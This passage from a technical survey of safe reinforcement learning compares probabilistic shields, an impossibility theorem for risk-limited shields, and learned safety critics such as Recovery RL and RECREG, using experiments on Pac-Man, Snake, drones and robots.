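Jansen and colleagues tested the ratio shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. The shield needs the probability of each ghost's next move, so they counted how often each ghost moved in each direction in small mazes, given roughly where the player was. They left the dots and the rewards out of the model because these do not affect safety. For one maze, this reduced the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$.

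That was still far too many to analyse at once, so the program looked only 10 steps ahead, handled one decision at a time, and calculated the risk from each ghost separately before combining the results. If one ghost has a 10% chance of catching the player and another has a 20% chance, the combined risk is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$. The short horizon also kept the comparison between actions useful, because over an unlimited time the chance of being caught is often 1 whatever the player does. It also limited how far errors in the ghost model could accumulate, since they grow with every extra step.

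The player learned through a simple form of Q-learning with three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. It gained 500 points for clearing the maze and 10 for each dot, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each step. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score: no shield | Score: shield | Games won: no shield | Games won: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
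| 9×7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze. In the largest maze, the shielded player never won, but it survived long enough to collect many more dots. The comparison somewhat overstates the shield's benefit, because the unshielded players were very weak and had no model of the ghosts.

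Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses against three and four ghosts to the 10-step horizon, which is too short to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player. Doing a separate calculation for each ghost may also have contributed. Each calculation assumes the player will take the best escape from that ghost, but this can lead straight to another ghost, so the combined figure can be too low.

In a second task, a fork-lift truck collected packages in a warehouse where other trucks were moving. The shield covered only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the truck finished 16% of its runs successfully, with an average score of −186. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to 31% and −27.6, and shielding eight raised them to 71% and 420. Shielding more crossings made little difference, so a designer who knows where the danger is can leave the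 agent unshielded elsewhere.

### Loosening the shield when the agent is stuck

A shield can also prevent an agent from making progress. Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening as a remedy. When the agent's performance stops improving, the program lowers $\delta$ slightly to permit more actions, and restores the old value as soon as the agent makes progress again. This takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already stored the failure probability of every action and only has to compare these probabilities with a new threshold.

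Suppose an additive shield allows the robot an extra risk of 0.5 percentage points per action, and a fallen tree blocks the inland detour. The robot waits in front of the tree until the allowance reaches 1 point, then crosses the ledge, after which the allowance returns to 0.5 points. But a lack of progress is not evidence that the danger has fallen. If the ledge were icy, with a 20% chance of a slip at each step, the shield would eventually let a robot that stayed stuck long enough walk on it too, unless the designer also set an upper limit. The Pac-Man experiments used this iterative weakening but included no comparison run without it, so its effect on the results is unknown.

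### Calculating only the near future

The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took about six hours to compute on a single processor, mostly for situations the player would never meet. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead computed the shield while the agent was acting. Their method suits agents that make decisions only at certain points, such as a robot that can turn only where two corridors cross.

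1. When the agent enters a corridor, the program works out every position that the other agents could occupy by the time it reaches the next crossing.
2. From each of these positions, it builds a small MDP that covers a fixed number of further steps.
3. It calculates the minimum failure probability of each turn the agent could take at the crossing.
4. If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the program drops the possibilities that this choice has ruled out and updates the result.
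5. When the agent arrives, the shield blocks the turns that are too risky.

The shield can use a ratio or an absolute limit. If every turn exceeds an absolute limit, it allows only the safest one.

Könighofer and colleagues tried this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake must eat all the apples of its own colour before the other does. Looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. For 20 steps, the average was under a second but the worst case was about three seconds, and near 30 steps the average passed 10 seconds. A simple Q-learning agent with a 15-step shield never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while an agent that had learned and played without a shield won 54.

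In another experiment, agents with a 1% limit earned slightly less during training than one with a 50% limit. The stricter shield kept the snake away from any apple that carried a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

The method has no guaranteed limit on computation time, so the agent must be able to wait safely if the shield has not finished computing. It also ignores everything beyond the horizon. Suppose a corridor without exits leads to a drop 20 steps away and the robot cannot turn round. A shield with a 10-step horizon assigns zero risk to entering the corridor, and by the time the drop is within 10 steps, the robot can no longer avoid it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but even this would fail if several such corridors followed one another.

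*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that connects shields to standard reinforcement learning software. The designer supplies a model, a safety rule and an absolute limit on risk. In the paper's sample program, the shield forbids any action with more than a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least dangerous ones. The toolkit also includes small grid worlds and generates their models automatically. In these worlds, moves can have random results, and other agents can behave randomly or as opponents.

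The designer can also calculate the worst-case risk by replacing the random events in a model with the moves of an opponent. This choice can matter more than the limit. A 5% limit easily permits a step on the ledge if slips are random, but no limit below 100% would permit it if an opponent controls them.

### Why limits on single actions do not limit the total

Every shield described so far in this section judges one action at a time and assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. On the ledge, each step has a minimum failure probability of 1%, because the robot could step inland next. A shield with a limit of 1% per action therefore permits every step, but a robot that paces the ledge for 100 steps has a 63% chance of falling.

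A designer who wants to keep the total risk below 5% might divide it among the steps. If an episode can last 100 steps, each step may then add at most 0.05%. This limits the total, but it also rules out the ledge, where each step carries a 1% risk. The robot has to take the detour even though crossing the ledge would carry a total risk of only 3.94%. Dividing the 5% among four steps instead gives a limit of 1.25% per step, which permits both crossing the ledge and pacing on it endlessly. The right divisor is the number of risky steps the agent will take, which a shield that evaluates each action separately cannot determine.

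Assuming the worst about the agent's later actions doesn't help either. Jansen and colleagues considered a shield that allows an action only if the failure probability stays below a limit whatever the agent does next. They point out that this shield may be too restrictive and may sometimes leave the agent with no permitted action. It would also keep the agent off the ledge, where the maximum failure probability is 100%.

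The shield therefore has to take the agent's earlier actions into account. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that faces two optional risks of 10% each, followed by an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit on the total risk is 20%. Taking one optional risk brings the total to $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. So the agent may take the second optional risk only if it skipped the first, and its current situation may not show whether it did.

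### The impossibility theorem

Keeping track of past actions is not enough. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep the failure probability of every policy within the limit;
- leave every policy that already meets the limit completely unchanged.

A classical shield does both when the limit is zero. The theorem shows that doing both is no longer possible if the designer tolerates any risk.

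The proof needs an environment of only five states: a start, two rooms, a failure state and a safe end. A coin toss sends the agent from the start to the left or the right room. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one. With a limit of 50%, the agent has these options:

| Door in left room | Door in right room | Failure probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
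| Fatal | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 50% | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 100% | No |

Suppose the coin sends the agent to the left room, where it tries to open the fatal door. Its policy might choose the safe door in the right room, and such a policy meets the limit. A shield that leaves all acceptable policies alone must therefore let the agent open the fatal door. By the same argument, it must allow the fatal door in the right room. The shield then also allows a policy that chooses the fatal door in both rooms and always fails.

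A shield has difficulty enforcing a limit on the probability of failure because that probability depends on what the agent would do in every situation that chance might produce, and the shield observes only the situation that occurred. This does not matter when the limit is zero, because the shield can then judge each choice separately. For example, if chance could send the agent to either of two rooms, choosing a fatal door in one room breaks the limit whatever the agent would choose in the other.

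The same thing can happen at realistic risk levels. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to a northern or a southern ledge. Crossing either ledge is a single decision with an 8% chance of a fall, and the robot can take a safe detour instead. If the limit on total risk is 5%, the robot may follow a plan that crosses only one of the ledges and takes the detour at the other, because the total risk is 4%. It may not follow a plan that crosses whichever ledge it reaches, because the total risk is then 8%.

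One solution would be to inspect the agent's whole policy and calculate its failure probability directly. But the component would then no longer be a shield in the usual sense, because a shield works with any agent and needs to observe only its current choice. The calculation would also go out of date whenever the agent learned something new.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can have both properties, so Heck and colleagues designed one that keeps the guarantee about safe policies and another that keeps the guarantee about the limit. Both continuously record the agent's behaviour, but they are based on opposite assumptions about the situations that did not occur.

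**The optimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the incurred risk, which is the extra danger that the agent has accepted so far:

$$\sum_{k} P(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Here $P(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ along the agent's path, $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the minimum failure probability at that point, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the minimum after the agent chooses $d_k$. The shield allows the choice as long as the sum is at most the limit minus the minimum failure probability at the start. Once the sum would exceed that amount, the shield allows only the safest actions.

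On the ledge, the robot's first step adds 1% to the sum. The second adds 0.99%, because there is a 1% chance that the robot falls before taking it. The sum is 3.94% after four steps and 4.90% after five, and a sixth would bring it to 5.85%. With a limit of 5%, the robot can cross the ledge with one step to spare, but if it starts pacing, the shield soon sends it inland. This avoids the 63% chance of a fall without needlessly closing the route.

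The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can also permit policies that exceed it. In the example with two ledges, crossing either one adds 0.5 × 8% = 4% to the robot's overall chance of falling. The shield permits either crossing, but a robot that always crosses falls 8% of the time.

**The pessimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the maximum failure probability and credits the agent with incurred safety for each choice that lowers that probability. It permits a risky action only when the credit is large enough to guarantee that the failure probability stays within the limit. This shield is always safe, but it often forbids every risky action. A robot on the single ledge could pace there forever, so stepping onto the ledge earns no credit and the shield forbids it. With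 the two ledges, it forbids both crossings.

However, it can be more flexible than a classical shield. In the example with two optional risks of 10%, it blocks the earlier one because the agent might take both. Once the agent has passed that point safely, the total can no longer exceed 19%, and the shield permits the later one. If the agent instead takes the earlier risk with probability one half, its incurred risk is 4.5%, below the 10% that the optimistic shield allows. Its incurred safety is only 4.05%, while the pessimistic shield requires 7.1%.

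### Saturated shields and how to build them

Between these extremes, Heck and colleagues define a saturated shield as one that keeps every policy within the limit and would break that limit if it left any more policies unchanged. With the two ledges and a limit of 5%, one saturated shield always permits the northern crossing and permits the southern one with a probability of at most 25%. Another swaps these rules, and a third permits each crossing with a probability of at most 62.5%. All three allow a total risk of exactly 5%, so there is no safety reason to prefer one, and the choice should depend on which route is more useful for the task.

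Saturated shields always exist, but the general proof gives no method for finding one, so Heck and colleagues approximate them from records of what the agent has tried to do. Their program starts with a classical shield and goes through each recorded choice and the events that led to it. It adds a choice to the permitted list only if the worst policy that the enlarged list would allow still meets the overall limit. Running the program on a finished log produces an offline shield, while running it between episodes as the agent acts produces an online shield. Here "online" means learning from the agent's attempts, not looking a few steps ahead.

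On the single ledge, the robot tries to take its first step in episode one, and the shield sends it on the detour. The program then checks that step, calculates a worst-case failure risk of 1%, and permits it from the next episode on. The second, third and fourth steps become available in the same way, one per episode, so the robot makes its first full crossing in episode five if it hasn't already slipped. The program later permits a fifth step, which brings the total risk to 4.90%, and blocks a sixth.

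The order of the records can matter because situations selected by chance share the available risk. Different actions in the same situation don't share it, since the agent can take only one of them. If the coin first sends the robot to the northern ledge, the program permits that crossing and will then always refuse a definite choice to cross the southern one, even if the southern route is far more profitable. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early records with another shield so that less useful choices don't use up the risk first.

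They show that it is unsafe to permit a choice as soon as the program has checked it, rather than waiting until the end of the episode. In an episode that begins with the northern ledge, the program would find a total failure risk of 4% and let the robot cross. In an episode that begins with the southern ledge, starting from the same shield, it would again find 4% and let the robot cross. The policy as a whole would fail 8% of the time. Updating the shield only between episodes prevents this because the list of permitted choices is fixed before the coin toss.

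### Safety against permissiveness in tests

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe actions, and one that acted at random. They measured permissiveness as the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps. The table shows results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone task, with a limit of 20%.

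| Shield | Failure probability | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% |

The classical shield prevented every failure, which the limit did not require, by replacing almost four choices in five. The additive shield replaced none and exceeded the limit. The online shield stayed within the limit and let through more than twice as many choices as the classical shield. The offline shield, built from a million recorded steps, used all of the permitted risk. The figures for the online and optimistic shields come from simulation, which is why the optimistic shield appears slightly worse than no shield.

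With a limit of 5%, the additive shield allowed 21.1% of the same agent's choices and failed only 0.1% of the time. It had no useful setting between near-total caution and no protection, at least among the three limits tested. Results for other tasks were mixed:

| Task and agent | Limit | Failure without a shield | Classical: allowed | Additive: failed / allowed | Online: failed / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
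| Power, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 1.0% / 79.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.4% |
| Small drone, timid | 5% | 1.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% / 72.8% | 0.8% / 81.1% |
| Small drone, random | 20% | 96.2% | 72.2% | 5.2% / 83.9% | 0% / 72.2% |
| Large drone, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% |

In the power task, small risks added up to a large one. With a nominal limit of 1%, the additive shield never intervened, and the agent failed in almost half of all cases. In the last two rows, however, the additive shield stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online shield. It does not guarantee that the limit will hold, but a designer who could test it beforehand might reasonably prefer it there.

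With the random drone, the online shield allowed no more choices than the classical one. The online shield records each choice together with everything that preceded it, and an agent that acts at random presumably seldom repeats a whole history. A memoryless version, which stores permissions by state alone, did better, allowing 81.2% of choices with a failure probability of 2.7%. With the greedy agent on the same task, it allowed only 23.9%.

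The timid drone met the 5% limit without help, but the online shield still replaced about 19% of its choices. The impossibility theorem does not explain this, because it only rules out a shield that leaves every acceptable policy alone. For any single acceptable policy, some saturated shield leaves that policy alone. The unnecessary interference must therefore come from how the program built the shield, either because it had not yet checked enough histories or because it had accepted other choices first.

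Permissiveness is also an imperfect measure of excessive caution, because one blocked choice at the only entrance to a short route can reduce reward more than dozens of blocked choices elsewhere. Heck and colleagues did not report how much reward the shielded agents earned. The extra freedom also requires more computation and memory. In the small drone task, the online shield handled about 700 decisions a second and used 432 megabytes of additional memory, compared with 2,700 decisions a second and 2 megabytes for the classical shield. The probabilistic shields require the true transition probabilities of the environment, whereas a classical shield requires only a list of which transitions are possible.

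## Learned risk estimates that block or replace actions

Robot designers rarely know the environment's true transition probabilities. A safety critic doesn't need them because it learns from failures alone. But a new agent has no failures to learn from, so its critic is least accurate when the agent is least skilled. Three methods from 2020 address this problem. One first trains the critic in a setting where failures are harmless, another adds a policy that returns the agent to safety, and the third makes the critic overestimate the risk.

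### Training the critic before the task

Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent practise where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot, before it learns the real task. The designer only needs to supply a signal that a failure has occurred.

1. The agent practises a simple task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied behaviour as well as high reward. The variety exposes the agent to many kinds of failure.
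2. At intervals, the program runs a few episodes with the filter switched on and uses them to train the critic.
3. In the real task, the filter removes every action that scores above the risk threshold $\epsilon$ and the agent chooses among the rest:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. The critic's score also enters the policy's training, through an automatically adjusted penalty, so that the policy learns to propose fewer risky actions.

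Suppose the robot's policy would enter the ledge 70% of the time, take the detour 20% and wait 10%. The critic scores entering the ledge at 3.94%. With a threshold of 3%, the filter removes that option, and the robot takes the detour two-thirds of the time and waits the other third.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand handling an object. While learning new tasks, their agents fell or dropped the object substantially less often than agents trained with standard deep reinforcement learning or earlier safe methods. They also learned faster and more steadily. The failure comparison does not count failures during the practice phase.

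The real task may also differ from practice, and the second phase updates the policy but not the critic. If the practice ledge had a 0.5% chance of a slip per step, the critic would estimate the risk of a crossing at about 2%. If the chance on the real ledge were 1%, the filter would permit a crossing even though its risk exceeds the 3% threshold.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

Filtering works only if the policy proposes something acceptable. A robot halfway along the ledge whose policy always proposes the next step forward gives the filter nothing to choose from. The *Recovery RL* method of Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore uses two policies:

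1. Before the agent starts on the task, the program learns from stored data which situations lead to violations of the safety rule.
2. A task policy learns to maximise reward and ignores safety.
3. When the critic's score indicates that a violation is likely, a recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety.

On the ledge, the recovery policy would step away from the edge. Neither policy has to balance reward against safety, which is hard to do with a single penalty.

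Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that optimise reward and safety together, through constraints or a modified reward. They used six simulated tasks, including two object-handling tasks and one image-based navigation task, and a physical robot that used images to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL performed best in every task. It traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. Because these figures are ratios, they do not show whether the remaining violations were rare enough for any particular use.

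### Overestimating danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues dispensed with the practice phase. Their critic learns during the task itself and errs on the side of caution because of an extra term in its training objective:

$$\min_{Q_C}\; \alpha\Big(E_{\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)] - E_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}E_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

The last part is the ordinary error between the score and its target $y$. The part multiplied by $\alpha$ raises the scores of actions that the current policy $\pi$ chooses more often than they occur in the stored data.

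The effect is easy to calculate for a critic that stores each score separately. If the policy now chooses an action with probability $\pi$, and the action makes up a fraction $\beta$ of the stored choices in that state, the objective is smallest at

$$Q_C = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the robot took the ledge in 10% of its past attempts and the detour in the rest, but its policy now chooses each route with equal probability. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the score for the ledge rises from 3.94% to 7.94%, while the score for the detour falls slightly below zero. Individual scores can therefore be too low, but their average over the policy's choices never is. The overestimate shrinks as the stored data come to resemble the policy's choices, unless the filter keeps the agent from trying the action.

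The agent proposes an action and carries it out only if its score is below a threshold, which the program recalculates after each round of episodes:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability that the designer allows and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. The threshold can be much lower than $\chi$. If $\chi$ is 3%, the discount factor is 0.99 and there were no failures in the previous round, the threshold is 0.03%, so an accurate critic would rule out any step on the ledge.

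In practice, the program draws up to 100 proposals and picks the one with the lowest score among those that pass. If none passes, it picks the lowest score anyway. Taken literally, the agent always executes the least dangerous of its proposals, so the threshold makes no difference. Reward then influences behaviour only by affecting which actions the policy proposes.

### The bound on failures during training

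Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\omega$, every new policy satisfies

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the new policy's failure probability. On the right, $\zeta$ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, and it shrinks with more samples. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much danger an action adds. The term with $\epsilon_C$ accounts for the change from one policy to the next. $\delta$ limits the size of that change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average difference in danger that the change makes in any state.

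The proof assumes that each update solves its constrained problem and keeps the new policy within $\delta$ of the old one. The critic must also overestimate. If it underestimates, $\Delta$ is negative and the bound gets looser.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the term with $\epsilon_C$ equals about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If an update made the agent's actions in some state 1 percentage point more dangerous on average, the term would be 14. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound would then be uninformative unless $\Delta$ were around 0.14, which would cancel the term. A critic that overestimated risk by that much would block a great deal of safe behaviour.

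Another theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer lowers $\chi$ over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the training at most doubles the bound. The analysis also shows that more caution, in the form of a lower $\chi$, slows the guaranteed rate at which the policy approaches the best return.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues admit that even when they set the failure-rate limit to zero, their agents still failed. Early in training, the network's scores are wrong, and the theory does not account precisely for that error. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, so the protection was weakest early on, when the agent was also least competent.

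In the five simulated tasks, a point and a car each had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it and, in a separate task, keep a block inside a boundary, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines were an ordinary learner, the same learner with a penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimization (CPO), and a critic that measured its uncertainty with an ensemble of networks. With a limit of 3%, the conservative critic cut failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures, but later in training. In the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

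### Two thresholds for switching

All three methods leave open how sure the agent should be of a rescue before it takes a risk. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied this with a cart that balances a pole while moving to a chosen position, and with a drone that flies to chosen points. In both, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent cannot stop when it gets into trouble.

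They first trained a safety policy in a simulator for at least two million steps, then froze it. Its critics estimate how many steps the policy would need to return the system to a calm state, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. Other critics predict the safety margin. If the predicted margin is too small, the program sets the step estimate to 500, the length of an episode.

A second, exploring policy then learns to reach goals, and two thresholds determine which policy acts. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to restore calm. Control returns to the exploring policy when the safety policy would need fewer than 30 steps after the exploring policy's next action. The gap between the thresholds stops the two policies from alternating at every step.

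With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but crashed far too often. Thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. The drone was safest with equal thresholds, and a gap between them made its behaviour less stable, so the right setting depends on the machine.

With the best versions of the safe method, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the drone at most 7 in a million, and some runs had none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes but reached about 98% of the cart's goals, compared with about 70% for the safe version. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues attribute the shortfall to goals near the ends of the track, which the safety policy kept the cart from reaching. Those goals were inside the permitted range, so the method was too cautious there.

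Every mistake with the 70 and 30 thresholds happened while the safety policy was in control. The program had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the crash, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in that situation. One of the four safety policies produced no mistakes in three runs, while the worst produced more than 25 in one run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching earlier when the critics' estimates differ and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

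The switching rule may contribute to the delay. While the exploring policy is in control, the program checks whether the safety policy could still recover if it took over now. It does not check the action that the exploring policy is about to take, so a bad action affects the estimate only at the next step.

### Judging an action by the best available rescue

Whether a filter is too cautious also depends on which policy's future behaviour the critic predicts. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) criticise Recovery RL for using a critic that scores the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies. An action may then look dangerous only because the task policy would act badly afterwards, even though the recovery policy could take over in time. RECREG instead estimates how likely failure is if the agent takes the action and a backup policy controls everything after it.

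When the robot is about to step onto the ledge, its probability of failure is 3.94% under the combined behaviour if it goes on to the charger, and 1% under the backup policy, which turns inland. A threshold of 3% blocks the step under the combined score but permits it under RECREG's. But an accurate combined score covers the whole future, so one threshold limits the total risk. RECREG's score covers only one risky action, and the agent can take another at the next step.

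RECREG therefore works with a risk budget:

1. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. A failure costs the same whenever it happens, which avoids the distortion caused by ordinary discounting.
2. The task policy proposes an action.
3. The program estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy.
4. If the estimate is below the threshold $\epsilon_t$ for that step, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.

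The whole run stays within the overall limit if the thresholds for all steps add up to no more than that limit, the estimates are correct, and the backup policy meets the limit from the start. Dividing the limit equally among the steps meets the first condition, but Goodall and Belardinelli call this typically over-conservative. They prefer a running budget, from which the program subtracts only the immediate risk of each action. With a limit of 5%, the threshold is 4.04% after the robot's first ledge step, and the robot can take five steps in all, as under the optimistic shield.

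These larger thresholds add up to more than 5%, so the theorem does not cover them. Under the running budget, the risk of failure can exceed the limit. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of putting the robot on ice, where even the backup policy falls half the time. The action's total risk is 5%, but its immediate risk is zero. Under a 6% limit, a robot that misses the ice still has its full budget and may try again. With up to two attempts, it falls 9.5% of the time.

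### RECREG with and without a model

RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them by counting what happened after each action, and the model-free mode learns the failure probability directly. Goodall and Belardinelli tested them on small problems with ten random seeds. In Media Streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and loses a point each time it uses the fast connection. Bridge Crossing is a slippery grid with lava. In Mini Pacman, the agent earns a point for reaching the food and must avoid a ghost for the whole episode. Each cell shows the average return and the share of episodes without a violation.

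| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | −21.4 / 95.1% | −22.9 / 98.5% | −21.7 / 96.1% |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 1.00 / 100% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 1.00 / 99.8% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 / 99.7% | 0.063 / 98.4% | 0.912 / 89.4% |

The lack of a model made little difference in the first two tasks. In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, the model-free player usually got the food but broke the rule in more than a tenth of episodes. The model-based player was nearly safe enough but earned almost nothing. When given the true probabilities, the same method was both safe and successful, so the task did not force a choice between safety and success.

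In the exact mode, RECREG also earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield that distributes risk among the possible next states, in all four tasks where both were tested. The evidence against Recovery RL is weaker because, in most tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli set its threshold to the total limit divided by the episode length, a rule they call over-conservative. Its caution may therefore come from the threshold rather than from how it scores actions.

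Another baseline, QL-λ, is Q-learning with a fixed penalty for breaking the rule. In a grid world with a complicated rule, reward shaping that added a penalty for moving closer to a violation made QL-λ's policy collapse to the safest behaviour available, which earned no reward. A different kind of shaping, which encouraged the agent to return quickly to the rule's starting condition, improved both safety and reward. With the first kind of shaping, RECREG's model-free mode became somewhat unstable and settled on an inferior policy but did not collapse.

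For larger problems, RECREG uses DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its surroundings from images and trains policies inside that model. In Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG broke this rule at a rate of 2.5 per 10,000, compared with 17.9 for DreamerV3 alone, and the two scored about the same. In three Safety Gym tasks, RECREG reduced violations by 89% to 96%, but it lowered the return by 22% in one task and by around 60% in the other two. These experiments used a fixed threshold of 1% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee.

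### Guarantees with and without a model

The learned methods need conditions that are harder to meet or to check than those of a classical shield.

| Method | What has to be true | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | The model includes every possible transition | No failures, from the first step |
| RECREG, exact | The transition probabilities are correct and the step thresholds add up to the limit | Total risk within the limit, from the first step |
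| RECREG, model-based | The agent has tried every action in every state often enough | Total risk within the limit with high probability, from then on |
| RECREG, model-free | The agent tries every action in every state without end | Total risk within the limit once the estimates have converged |
| Conservative critic | The critic overestimates and each update is small and accurate | A bound on each new policy's failure probability |
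| Pre-trained critic | Its scores are accurate in the new task | Total risk within the threshold |

The theorem can require a very large number of trials. For Bridge Crossing, with 400 positions, a four-step horizon and the experiments' error tolerance of 0.0005, the formula gives roughly 26 billion trials of every action in every position, not counting its constant and logarithmic factors. The agents did well with far less experience, but the theorem does not explain why.

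The visits also have to include dangerous actions, which a working filter prevents. A designer can get examples of these actions from a simulator or old records of failures, but the guarantee then depends on how closely those sources match the real environment. A classical shield also depends on a description of the world, but an engineer can at least read its list of transitions and look for missing ones. A neural network's scores come with no such list, and in the switching study the critics' weaknesses became apparent only after the crashes.

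## What an agent learns while a shield protects it

Shields and filters protect an agent only while they are running, and a designer may have good reasons to switch them off after training. A filter uses computing power at every step and may be more cautious than the task requires. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, add that removing the shield can make a trained agent easier to verify formally. Whether removal is safe depends on whether the agent has learned to avoid danger itself or relies on the shield.

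### Why a protected agent may not learn caution

As in the water tank example, an agent has no reason to stop proposing an action that the shield corrects if it credits that action with the reward it actually receives. Suppose a shield keeps the robot off the ledge. Proposing the ledge and proposing the detour then both lead to the detour and have a value of 10, so a robot that breaks ties at random will propose the ledge half the time.

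If the designer then removes the shield, half of the robot's trips will start on the ledge. The robot has never stood there, so it has never seen the results of pacing, walking on or turning back. Its Q-values for those actions are either unchanged from their initial settings or extrapolated by a neural network from other places.

In their study of online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues tried to supply the missing feedback with an informed shield, which gives the agent a reward of −100 each time it blocks an action.

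### Two experiments with different results

Könighofer and colleagues tested this on the two-player Snake game with a deep Q-learning agent. They trained it for 270,000 steps without a shield, with an ordinary shield, with an informed shield that blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%, and with another that blocked those above 50%. The reward encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake, which meant getting close to it. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

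| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well. Without it, the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. The penalties closed less than half of that gap. The gap is far too large to be explained by chance variation between games, but the results include no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

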